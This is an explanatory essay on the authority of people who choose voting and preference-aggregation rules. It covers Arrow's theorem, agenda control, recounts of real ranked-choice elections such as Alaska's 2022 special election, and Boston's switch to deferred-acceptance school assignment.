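# The Authority of Those Who Choose Voting and Preference-Aggregation Rules

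## What does the designer of an aggregation rule decide?

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into collective decisions. Its modern history begins in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about who should win an election when voters rank the candidates differently. Medieval writers had already proposed versions of both men's answers. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its mathematical form in 1951, and it is now used in economics, political science, philosophy and computer science. Much of the field rests on the fact that identical votes can lead to different decisions under different counting procedures. Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure, because the votes themselves cannot determine which one to use. What that person decides, and what could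 give anyone the right to decide it, are questions for political philosophy as much as for mathematics.

### A committee of three

Suppose a committee of three has to pick one of three projects, A, B and C. The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The full list of everyone's rankings is a profile. An aggregation rule, such as a voting rule, is a procedure that turns each possible profile into one collective decision or ranking. It has to cover every possible profile because the designer (anyone who selects or builds an aggregation rule for others) usually has to settle on the rule before knowing how people will vote.

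An obvious rule is to compare the projects two at a time and let the majority decide each comparison. Two members prefer A to B and two prefer B to C, yet two also prefer C to A. Whichever project the committee picks, a majority would rather have a different one. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses the three-person version to introduce the subject.

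An axiom is a formally stated property that a rule may have or lack, such as "the result is always a ranking and never a circle". The term is slightly misleading because nobody claims that these axioms are self-evident in the way the axioms of geometry were supposed to be. Arrow described his as "value judgments".

Designers have plenty of rules to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a formula for counting them. With only two options and three voters, no abstentions and ties allowed, there are 8 profiles and 3 possible results for each, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules. Five voters bring the number above 1.8 quadrillion. Most of these are silly (under one of them the less popular option always wins), and practical debate turns on a few, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines along these lines:

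- Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins.
- In a two-round runoff, which the French use to elect their president, the top two options from a plurality vote face each other in a second vote unless one of them already has more than half.
- In an instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting, voters submit rankings once, and the officials who count them keep striking out the option with the fewest first places until some option holds more than half.
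- Under the Borda count, an option earns one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it, and the highest total wins.
- A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in one-on-one majority votes.

The last of these is a kind of option, not a rule, and as the committee shows, there may not be one. *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?* (Stairs 2024) reports that plurality was still the most common rule in the United States, and that places including Alaska and Maine used instant runoffs for some elections.

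### Arrow's theorem

Borda, Condorcet and their successors looked for faults in particular procedures. Arrow instead listed the properties that a decent rule ought to have and asked which rules have all of them.

His setting is a fixed group of people and a fixed set of options. Each person $i$ has a ranking $R_i$ of the options, complete and transitive, with ties allowed. (Transitive means that whoever puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also puts $x$ above $z$.) A rule $F$ assigns to every profile $\langle R_1, \ldots, R_n\rangle$ a collective comparison $R$ of the same options. In their modern form, the conditions are these:

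1. Universal domain: $F$ yields a result for every logically possible profile.
2. Collective rationality: $R$ is always complete and transitive, so it is a proper ranking and never a circle.
3. Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the group ranks $x$ strictly above $y$.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person compares $x$ and $y$ the same way in two profiles, then the group compares $x$ and $y$ the same way in both, whatever people think of the other options.
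5. No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking matches in every profile, regardless of what everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, every procedure for building a group ranking out of individual rankings has at least one of five flaws: it cannot handle some ballots, it sometimes ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, it can overrule a unanimous group, it can let opinions about C change how A ranks against B, or it always gives one person their way.

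Independence is the hardest of the five to grasp, and the Borda count shows how a rule can break it. Suppose seven voters rank four candidates. Three rank them A, B, C, X; two rank them B, C, A, X; and two rank them C, A, B, X. The Borda totals are 15 for A, 14 for B, 13 for C and 0 for X. Then the last four voters move X up, so that two now rank the candidates B, C, X, A and the other two C, X, A, B. No voter has changed how they rank A, B and C relative to each other, yet the order of those three reverses, with 13 points for C, 12 for B and 11 for A. X is still last, with 6.

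### Which property to give up

A designer facing three or more options must therefore give up at least one attractive condition, and Arrow's proof doesn't settle which. Hardly anyone wants a dictator. Dropping Pareto allows rules that are no better, such as a ranking fixed in advance that no vote can change. Relaxing collective rationality looks more reasonable but helps little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if a designer keeps transitivity for strict preference and gives it up only for ties, every rule that meets the other conditions gives each member of some group a veto.

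Restricting the domain is a more serious proposal. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The median voter's favourite then beats every other option. But single-peakedness is a fact about the voters, so a designer cannot write it into the rule. A designer can perhaps encourage it by having people deliberate before they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments consistent with that idea but adds that it needs more testing.

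Almost every familiar voting rule for three or more options violates the remaining condition, independence. Some theorists do not consider this a loss. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls the condition "unjustifiably strong" and proposes a modified one. Gerry Mackie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, objects to the word "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Their opinions of Ralph Nader could have, since he was on the ballot, but the condition excludes both. Iain McLean defends independence, arguing that without it a rule becomes grossly open to manipulation. Under the Borda count, for instance, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. McLean's argument has merit, but only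 as a matter of degree, because a theorem by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, under natural assumptions, no voting rule guarantees sincere voting.

The designer can also keep all five conditions and avoid Arrow's impossibility result by changing the ballot. Arrow's rules use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen thought richer information might be justified, and even necessary, at least for judging how well off a society is. Voters can also give grades or scores instead of rankings. So the designer decides what people can express, as well as how to count it.

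### Outcomes, rules and criteria

People who argue about voting reform often confuse three choices. The first is the outcome, such as which project a committee funds. The second is the rule. The third is the criteria for judging rules, meaning which properties make one rule better than another and how much weight each property deserves. When people vote under an existing rule, they determine the outcome but not the rule. A designer can pick a rule without thinking about the criteria, in which case the criteria come from habit or convenience.

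Besides axioms, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists criteria such as ease of use, legality, how much information voters must provide, and whether the rules lead to different results in practice. It warns against underrating ease of use, citing plurality, which is the simplest rule and the most widely used despite its many flaws.

The criteria can conflict. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner (the candidate who beats each of the others head-to-head) when there is one will sometimes give a group of voters a better result if they stay at home. A designer may well want to elect that candidate and also never penalise people for voting, but has to decide which matters more. The dispute between supporters of Borda and Condorcet requires a similar judgement. Michael Dummett and Donald Saari have sided with Borda,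 and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams with Condorcet. More calculation is unlikely to settle the dispute, since both camps accept the same theorems.

With only two options the conflict seems to vanish, but the designer still has to decide whether the rule should treat them alike. Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule with four appealing properties. It gives a result for every combination of votes. It is anonymous, so swapping ballots between voters changes nothing. It is neutral, meaning that it treats the options alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result. And it is positively responsive, so one changed vote is enough to break a tie. This doesn't prove that designers should always use majority rule for yes-or-no questions, because they may have good reason to reject one of these properties. Designers who require two thirds of a jury's votes for a conviction,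 for example, deliberately violate neutrality, because the presumption of innocence gives them a reason to make conviction harder than acquittal.

The neutrality axiom is different from the neutrality of a designer. The axiom requires a rule to treat all options alike, while a neutral designer refuses to favour one ethical view over another. The economist Shengwu Li defends a version of designer neutrality, "informed neutrality between reasonable ethical positions", in *Ethics and market design* (2017). Neither kind of neutrality implies the other. For example, someone who insists on simple majority for juries has chosen a rule that satisfies the axiom, but has also taken a side against everyone who thinks that convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty.

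Sometimes no rule can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality. Suppose the committee's rule must always name a single winner, and A is replaced by B, B by C and C by A on every ballot. The ballots still contain the same three rankings, though different members now hold them, so anonymity requires the winner to stay the same. But neutrality requires the winner to change along with the labels. The committee can let its chair break the tie, which gives up anonymity, or favour whichever project is already under way, which gives up neutrality. It could also draw lots, but then the votes alone no longer determine the winner.

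### Power and authority

Many kinds of people design aggregation rules. Some draft constitutions or sit in legislatures. Others are election officials, or chairs who decide the order in which a meeting votes. Economists who work in market design do it too. Alvin Roth's work helped shape kidney exchange, according to Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), and other economists have built the procedures cities use to assign children to schools. Software developers who decide how an app combines its users' ratings are also designers, though they probably don't think of themselves that way.

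People who set a group's voting procedure have power, in the sense that they can affect what the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three voters with these rankings: B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. A moderator puts the candidates to a series of one-on-one votes and drops the loser each time. A beats B, then C beats A, then D beats C, so D is elected, although every voter prefers B to D. Without altering a ballot, a moderator who knows these rankings can get any of the four elected by changing the order of the votes. For example, B wins if the first vote is between A and C, and the winner faces D before B is brought in.

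Authority, in the sense that matters here, is a right to make a decision that others have reason to accept. The same encyclopedia entry uses the word differently when it describes an outside party with "the authority" to set the agenda or select the voting method. It means only that the party is in a position to do so. Political philosophers make a similar distinction for states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that, on a widely held view, a state can be an effective authority because enough people go along with its claims, and still lack legitimacy. People commonly go along with voting rules too, but most voters have never been asked whether they approve of plurality, and their silence is weak evidence that they do.

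The parallel with states has limits. Accounts of political authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include a justification for coercion, a power to impose duties and a claim-right to rule. A consulting economist has none of these over the public and does not need them. The economist does need to be able to explain the choice of rule to someone who loses under it but would have won under another reasonable one.

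The designer's right to choose a rule might be delegated by the elected officials who hired the designer. That right can be no stronger than the officials' own authority, and it weakens if they did not understand what they were approving. The right might also come from ethical expertise. If some people know better than others which criteria matter, perhaps they should choose, much as engineers choose the thickness of a beam. But social choice theorists have demonstrated skill in working out what follows from an axiom, which is different from knowing how much the axiom matters.

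The remaining possible basis for the designer's authority is the consent of the people affected. In November 2019, New York City's voters adopted ranked-choice voting for some of their own elections. *Introduction to the theory of voting I* (Pacuit, 2020) opens a course on voting theory with that headline. It is hard to think of a better answer to a loser who asks why this rule was used. But somebody had to word the proposal and leave other rules off the ballot, and the referendum itself needed a rule for counting the votes.

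## How often does the choice of rule change the result?

Textbooks like to show the power of voting rules with an invented election. In a popular one, 55 voters rank five candidates, and their ballots fall into six groups:

| Number of voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 18 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 12 | B, E, D, C, A |
| 10 | C, B, E, D, A |
| 9 | D, C, E, B, A |
| 4 | E, B, D, C, A |
| 2 | E, C, D, B, A |

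Plurality elects A, who has 18 first places against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. In a two-round runoff, A and B advance, and B wins the second round 37 to 18 because every voter who does not rank A first ranks A last.

An instant runoff takes four rounds. E has the fewest first places and drops out, which sends four ballots to B and two to C. The count is now A 18, B 16, C 12, D 9. D drops out next, and all nine ballots move to C, who now has 21. B is now last with 16 and drops out. Those ballots also move to C, since D and E are already out, and C beats A by 37 to 18.

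Five standard methods produce five different winners. The Borda count gives D 136 points, E 134, C 107, B 101 and A 72, so D wins. But E is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 37 to 18, C by 36 to 19, B by 33 to 22 and D by 28 to 27.

The example seems to come from Joseph Malkevitch, a mathematician at York College in New York. In *Who Should Win This Election*, Malkevitch (1999) gave his students 55 ballots on five choices and asked what democracies should learn if reasonable methods lead to different winners. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* applies the same five methods and adds one by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, which elects E by repeatedly eliminating the candidate ranked last on the most ballots until someone has a majority.

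The five-way split is fragile. If just one of the twelve voters in the second group swapped E and D, D would win both the Borda count and every one-on-one contest. Someone had to construct this profile carefully, and it shows only that rules can disagree this badly, not how often they do.

### Controlling the agenda

The moderator described earlier could get any of four candidates elected by reordering the votes, and the same can be done with three options. The American Mathematical Society describes 39 voters who prefer A to B by 25 to 14, B to C by 27 to 12, and C to A by 26 to 13. If they vote on two of the options and then put the winner against the third, the option the chair saves for last will win. If C is last, A beats B and then loses to C. If A is last, B beats C and then loses to A. The minutes would record two clear victories, each by roughly two to one, giving readers no reason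 to suspect that the order had mattered.

The chair can change the result by choosing the order of the options only because the majorities form a cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner and people vote sincerely, it wins in any order.

It also requires voters who don't see what the chair is doing. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, gives a case with the same rankings as the committee of three described earlier: A, B, C for the first member, B, C, A for the second and C, A, B for the third. The third member controls the agenda and wants C, so the committee votes on A against B and then on the winner against C. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins the first round and C the second. But the first member, who likes C least, can vote for B instead of A in the first round. B then wins that round and beats C in the second, which gives the third member their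 last choice.

A more strategic third member would have put B against C first and saved A for the final round. Everyone can work out that A would beat B in that round but lose to C. So the second member, who likes A least, has a reason to vote for C over their own favourite, B, and C wins. The agenda still gives the third member power, but to use it they must now correctly guess how the others will vote as well as know what they want.

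In a well-known study published in 1978, Charles Plott and Michael Levine described how they had used an agenda to influence a flying club's choice of aircraft and then tested the idea on groups in the laboratory. The laboratory tests matter more, because a single club meeting can't show what the same members would have chosen under another agenda. Later work suggests limits to what an agenda can do. Mackie cites a 2006 paper in which William Bianco and colleagues reanalysed experiments where committees voted on points in a two-dimensional space of policies. They found that 93% of the outcomes fell within the region that theorists predict for strategic voters, which usually lies near the centre, even though theory had suggested that a sequence of majority votes could lead almost anywhere. The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because the region was quite large in some of the experiments.

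### Riker and Mackie

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker used problems like these to attack the idea that elections reveal what the people want. Mackie (2009), in a later version of *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, breaks the argument into five steps:

1. Majority preferences can cycle.
2. When they do, the result can depend on the order of the votes, and so on whoever controls the agenda.
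3. Voters can always vote strategically, which hides their true preferences.
4. Different rules can pick different outcomes from the same preferences.
5. Nobody can therefore work back from a result to what the voters actually preferred.

Riker concluded that the results of democratic voting are arbitrary and meaningless. He still thought elections were worth having because they let voters remove officials, but he denied that the choice to remove one was in any sense correct.

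The fourth step matters most for the designer, but it doesn't establish arbitrariness on its own. A result can depend on the method without being arbitrary if there are good reasons to use that method. Mackie reports that Riker answered that no persuasive argument identifies any one rule as uniquely superior. Riker may have been right, but he needed a stronger claim. In the 55-voter election, D and E both have a respectable case, while A has a poor one because 37 of the 55 voters rank A last. The lack of a single best rule leaves the designer some discretion, but it doesn't make all rules equally good.

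Mackie's reply is mostly empirical. He argues that the common rules give different results in contrived examples but tend to agree when applied to real preferences, and that cycles are absent or trivial among mass electorates. Earlier estimates made cycles look common because theorists assumed an "impartial culture", in which every possible ranking is equally likely, and this assumption maximises the probability of a cycle. Mackie says that with even a slight departure from it, cycles become less likely as the number of voters grows. Real voters' preferences depart from it a good deal, since voters live in the same world and want some of the same things.

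He also argues that although someone might manipulate any one vote without being found out, it doesn't follow that they could manipulate every vote undetected. Where agenda control is a real danger, he suggests giving people equal access to the agenda.

### Recounting real elections

Riker and Mackie disagree about facts that researchers can now check, because many election offices publish their ranked ballots and anyone can recount them under another rule. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) examined 182 American single-winner instant-runoff elections in which no candidate won a majority of first-place votes. One, for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021, had no Condorcet winner. In the other 181, the Condorcet winner lost twice, a rate of 1.1%.

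Even that figure is somewhat high, because the database leaves out at least 100 elections in which a candidate won a first-round majority. Such a candidate also wins under plurality, under both kinds of runoff and in every one-on-one comparison, though not necessarily under Borda. With those elections included, the rate falls below 1%.

One of the two exceptions, the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, comes close to the textbook example in which each rule elects a different candidate. Among the last three candidates, Wright was ranked first on 3,297 ballots, Kiss on 2,982 and Montroll on 2,554, so a plurality count of those ballots elects Wright. The instant runoff eliminated Montroll and elected Kiss over Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Montroll beats Kiss one-on-one by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, so a rule that elects whoever beats each of the others one-on-one elects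 Montroll.

Larger collections support Mackie on cycles, at least for public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections, and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of its real and simulated elections. Condorcet methods differ only in how they choose a result when there is no Condorcet winner, so a designer who has decided to use one need not worry much about which.

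Condorcet winners were less common outside public elections. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online service that anyone can use to set up a ranked vote, and only 73.62% of them had a Condorcet winner. Some of the difference may come from ties, which are more likely in small groups, rather than from true cycles. But committees and clubs are more like these polls than like Maine's electorate.

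Agreement also depends on which rules a designer compares. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, turned sports results, music charts and city indices into thousands of small elections. They treated each race in a Formula 1 season, for example, as a voter who ranks the drivers. The two-round and instant runoffs agreed in 96% of cases, but Borda and plurality agreed in only 74%. The percentages don't carry over to politics, because these "voters" were not people and had 15 options to rank. The pattern might still hold there, since the two runoffs work in much the same way, while Borda uses a voter's whole ranking and plurality uses only the first choice.

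A small number of ballots can sometimes make similar rules elect different candidates. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes a race in which Resnick had 9,977 first-place votes, Manigo 8,176 and Hutchinson 8,147. Another 269 ballots ranked write-in candidates first. On those figures, a two-round runoff would be between Resnick and Manigo, and Resnick would win. An instant runoff eliminates the write-in candidates first and transfers their ballots. Those transfers put Hutchinson ahead of Manigo, and Hutchinson went on to win. The Borda result depends partly on how many points go to candidates a voter left unranked, which designers must also decide and few voters will ever hear about.

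Recounting the same ballots under different rules shows how often the rules disagree, but not which rule was right. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections, roughly half of them political, and concludes that instant runoff and Condorcet methods perform best. Choosing between those two still requires deciding which criteria matter. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* points out that instant runoff never elects the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, while Condorcet methods frequently do in its models. Whether that is a fault depends on how much first-place votes should matter.

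### Alaska, August 2022

The other exception raised this same issue in an election for national office. After Congressman Don Young died, Alaska held a special election for its only seat in the US House. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), it was the state's first election by instant runoff, which voters had approved in a 2020 referendum. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin.

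In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) reconstructed the ballots. Excluding write-in candidates, Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Begich had the fewest and was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, and the other 11,290 listed nobody else. Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

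Yet more voters ranked Begich above Peltola (87,859) than Peltola above Begich (79,451), and Begich also beat Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, which made him the Condorcet winner. If Palin had not run and voters had ranked the other candidates in the same order, he would have won the seat.

Recounting the ballots under the five textbook methods gives two different winners. Peltola wins under plurality and both kinds of runoff. Begich wins the one-on-one contests and the Borda count, with 189,076 points to Peltola's 170,717 and Palin's 149,644 if unranked candidates get no points. Rules that need more than a ranking are harder to test because the ballots only record rankings. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, estimated that Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find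 acceptable, and that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals then face each other.

Begich had the support of 87,859 voters against Peltola, which is 52.5% of those who expressed a preference between the two but only 46.6% of everyone who voted. The percentages differ because 21,272 people voted for Palin and ranked nobody else. Peltola's final total was 48.4% of everyone who voted, so neither candidate had an outright majority. Begich also had the fewest first places of the three, and Graham-Squire and McCune observe that Peltola's supporters would undoubtedly have protested if Begich had won. Palin does not win under any of these rules.

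### When voters adapt to the rule

All of these recounts assume that people would have filled in the same ballots under a different rule, but they might not have. In the 55-voter election, Borda elects D by two points. One of the twelve voters who rank the candidates B, E, D, C, A could submit E, B, C, A, D instead. This takes two points from D and gives one to E, so E wins by 135 to 134, a result the voter prefers. Voters who prefer D to E could respond by moving E to the bottom of their ballots.

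A designer who picks Borda for its formal properties may therefore not get them. A mechanism is a rule together with the way people report to it and the incentives this gives them, and an axiom that holds for the rule may fail for the mechanism. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, generalizes this objection. He argues that for any condition that some common rules satisfy and others don't, strategic voters can produce a violation under every one of those rules. He concludes that comparing rules by their axioms is misguided.

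In Lehtinen's models, strategic voting makes every common rule he has studied more likely to elect the candidate with the highest total utility, so he doesn't think it is bad. People with strong feelings have more reason to vote strategically, and broadly liked candidates attract more of those votes than candidates with fervent supporters and many opponents. This is less reassuring to readers who reject total utility as the test. His objection to axioms seems too strong. An axiom violation that could happen under every rule may still be much rarer under one than another, and Lehtinen himself treats the amount of strategic voting as an empirical question.

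There is some evidence on that question from Alaska. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that if 5,400 of the people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had put Begich first, they would have got their second choice instead of their third. (On the counts above, about 2,600 would have been enough.) Palin was a polarising figure and these voters could probably have foreseen her defeat, but few seem to have made the switch. In November the same three candidates ran again, with a fourth who took less than 2% of the vote. Palin's and Begich's supporters could now use the result from three months earlier as an almost perfect poll. Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, and Peltola won again, this time as the Condorcet winner. Under plurality, by contrast, people routinely abandon a favourite who cannot win. A designer probably keeps more control with a rule under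 which voters find it hard to work out how to vote tactically, although that is an odd reason to prefer a voting system.

### How large the power is

In American elections with no first-round majority, switching from instant runoff to a Condorcet method would have changed the winner in about one contest in ninety, if the ballots had stayed the same. Someone drafting a rule for elections decades away therefore has little power over who wins, and cannot predict whom the rule will help. Nobody could have known in 2020, for example, that Alaska's new system would help Peltola. The power grows when a contest is close, when the rules being considered differ as much as plurality and Borda, or when a small group has many options. The power is greatest for someone who already knows roughly what people want and can still choose the rule or the order of the votes, as the chair of a divided committee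 often can.

Recounting ballots under other rules probably misses part of the effect of the choice of rule, because a rule also affects who runs. Plurality tends to deter a third serious candidate from running, as Mackie notes, and people who don't run aren't on the ballots being recounted. In Alaska, a plurality primary first cuts the field to four. The August election had only three candidates because one of the four withdrew.

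Rare disagreements between voting rules can still have large effects. Burlington repealed instant runoff after its 2009 election. Maine uses instant runoff to allocate its Electoral College votes, so in a close enough presidential election, the choice between two respectable ways of counting Maine's ballots could decide who wins.

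## Does a designer's choice also shape social norms?

Recounting the same ballots under different rules shows how the choice of rule affects results. A rule can also change how people act, as tactical voting shows, and it might change how they judge a result, such as which complaints they consider fair. Each of these effects needs separate evidence, and changes in how people judge results are the hardest to observe.

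The best-documented case is school assignment in Boston. In July 2005, after two years of discussion with four economists, including Alvin Roth, the Boston School Committee replaced the procedure that the city had used since 1999 to assign children to public schools. Such a procedure is an aggregation rule in a broad sense, since it turns every family's ranking of schools into one collective decision about who goes where. In *The normative gap*, Zoë Hitzig (2019) uses the case to argue that economists can build an elaborate theory of justice into a public policy, and that doing so may make the policy harder to criticise on other grounds.

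### Three children and three schools

Hitzig explains the mechanisms with three students and three schools, and a similar example shows how they differ. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each need a place, and Elm, Oak and Pine have one seat each. Ann ranks the schools Oak, Elm, Pine. Ben and Cara both rank them Elm, Oak, Pine. In Boston, the district rather than the schools sets the order of priority at each school, based mainly on siblings, distance and a lottery number. At Elm the order is Ann, Cara, Ben, and at Oak it is Ben, Ann, Cara. The order at Pine makes no difference here.

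Economists call Boston's 1999 procedure immediate acceptance, or the Boston mechanism. The district first considers only first choices and fills each school's seats in order of priority, and those assignments are final. It then offers any remaining seats to students who listed the school second, and so on. Ann gets Oak because nobody else listed it first. Ben and Cara both listed Elm first, and Cara gets it because she has higher priority there. Ben's second choice, Oak, is already full, so he ends up at Pine. He had the highest priority at Oak and would have gotten the seat if he had listed it first.

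If Ben had listed Oak first, he would have got it. Cara would still have taken Elm, and Ann would have dropped from her first choice to her last. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting like this, so immediate acceptance is not strategy-proof. If families report truthfully, it does produce an efficient assignment, in which no child could do better without another doing worse.

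Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, each student applies to her first choice, and the applicants with the highest priority provisionally hold the seats. Anyone without a seat applies to her next choice, where she can displace a student with lower priority. Ann applies to Oak, while Ben and Cara apply to Elm, where Cara has priority over Ben. Ben then applies to Oak and displaces Ann. Ann applies to Elm and displaces Cara. Cara applies to Oak, where Ben has priority over her, and then gets a seat at Pine.

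This assignment is stable because no student prefers a school that has an empty seat or has taken someone with lower priority. But it isn't efficient. Ann and Ben would each rather have the other's seat, and Cara would be at Pine either way. If they swapped, Cara could object that Ben had got into Elm, where she has priority over him. Gale and Shapley showed that every student does at least as well under deferred acceptance as in any other stable assignment, so since this one isn't efficient, no mechanism can produce an assignment in this example that is both stable and efficient.

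Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for the students. A student loses nothing by ranking her favourite first, because if she doesn't get it, she still has her full priority at her next choice, as Ben did at Oak.

Under top trading cycles, students in effect trade their priorities. An arrow runs from each student to her favourite school and from each school to the student with the highest priority there. At least one loop must form. Each student in a loop gets the school her arrow leads to, and the district repeats the procedure with the remaining students and seats. Here the arrows run from Ann to Oak to Ben to Elm and back to Ann. Ann gets Oak, Ben gets Elm, and Cara gets Pine. The result is efficient, but it is not stable because this is the swap Cara could object to. The mechanism is strategy-proof because any loop a student could join remains available until she is assigned a school.

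| Mechanism | Ann | Ben | Cara | Always stable? | Always efficient? | Strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | Oak | Pine | Elm | No | Yes, if families rank truthfully | No |
| Deferred acceptance | Elm | Oak | Pine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | Oak | Elm | Pine | No | Yes | Yes |

### Results in Boston

Switching from one mechanism to another changes the school of at least two of the three children, but this example, like the election with 55 voters, makes the difference look larger than it usually is. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) applies all three mechanisms to the rankings Boston families submitted for the 2001–02 school year. For elementary schools, immediate acceptance gave 77.9% of students their first choice, top trading cycles 74.1% and deferred acceptance 73.7%. The share who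 got one of their top three choices was roughly the same under each.

The old mechanism was bound to give more children the school they ranked first than deferred acceptance would, since it puts everyone who ranks a school first ahead of everyone who ranks it second. Like the election recounts, the comparison holds the rankings fixed. The economists chose that assumption to find out whether the reform would do harm if families kept filling in the form as before. Because of it, the figures don't reliably show how many children got the school they really wanted.

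Averages can also hide who gains. In a model by Akbarpour, Kapor and Neilson (2022), students prefer a manipulable mechanism to a strategy-proof one if and only if they have an outside option, such as a private school. A family with a private school place can take a chance on the most popular public school, while a family without one has to choose more cautiously. The result may not apply to Boston, because the model assumes that schools have no priorities over students, and Boston's schools did.

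### How families responded

Boston's own school guide advised parents who wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice" to consider less popular schools. The guide itself put "first choice" in quotation marks. The volunteer-run West Zone Parents Group suggested listing a popular school first and a less popular one second as a "safe" choice. This was good advice because if more students list a school first than it has seats, nobody who lists it second can get in.

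Many families followed this logic. The Lyndon elementary school had 50 places, and 151 students ranked it first, but only 45 ranked it second. The Quincy had 112 places, and 187 students ranked it first and 35 ranked it second. District staff had doubted that parents were gaming the system. At their first meeting, the economists asked which elementary school was the most popular in the city, and the staff named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every family nearby ranked it first. The staff said of course not, because you couldn't get into the Lyndon without priority.

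Families who applied to schools open to the whole city were less careful. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats, and 618 students ranked it first. Another 536 ranked it second, with no chance of a place. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that these families lacked the help of neighbourhood parents' groups. Of the 15,135 students in their main sample, 2,910 put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and 782 of those got none of the schools they had listed. Of these 782, 63 would have got a place if they had left out the second school. They make up about 0.4% of the sample, which is a lower bound because it counts students harmed by only one kind of mistake.

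This is good evidence that a rule can shape behaviour. Several British regions also provide evidence, since they used similar mechanisms to match medical graduates to jobs and abandoned them after participants learned to game them. The parents' advice also comes close to a social norm, meaning a shared expectation about how a sensible family fills in the form. But all the Boston figures date from before the reform, so they can't show that families became candid afterwards. The economists thought people might take several years to trust that honesty was safe. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, evidently saw that families would need some persuading, since he sent the School Committee a memorandum on communications strategy about two months after the vote.

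### Why Boston chose deferred acceptance

Once officials had accepted the case against the old mechanism, they still had to pick a new one. A task force of community members spent more than a year meeting families and recommended top trading cycles. In *The Boston Public School Match*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues recall that the School Committee asked them how to think about the choice. They responded by asking whether anyone would mind if two students who each preferred the school in the other's neighbourhood traded priorities. They added that someone might, because transport could cost more, parents who walk their children to school may benefit the whole neighbourhood, and a family might sue if its child lost a seat to one with lower priority.

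At first nobody seemed to mind. As the discussion widened, opinion shifted, and Payzant recommended deferred acceptance. He wrote that some priorities, such as those for siblings, arguably belong to particular students at particular schools and "should not be traded away".

So the officials weighed stability against efficiency themselves. In asking them to, the economists came close to the informed neutrality that Li recommends, because they explained what depended on the choice and left the decision to the officials. The officials had less choice about strategy-proofness, because both mechanisms the economists proposed had it. The old mechanism didn't, and that was the problem the economists had come to fix.

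### Hitzig's argument

Market designers often describe their work as engineering, as Roth did in his 2002 article *The Economist as Engineer*. An engineer who builds a bridge applies science to a goal that someone else has set. Hitzig argues that the analogy fails in policy areas such as school assignment, where the goal is itself in dispute and the theory helps to define it. The Boston record gives her some support. Officials there hadn't asked for a strategy-proof mechanism. They learned of the idea from economists, who had to convince them that a system that ran smoothly every year was failing. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues compare that system to a patient with high blood pressure, who is in danger but has no visible symptoms. This comparison fits Hitzig's argument better than the bridge does, because the patient relies on the doctor to define health as well as restore it.

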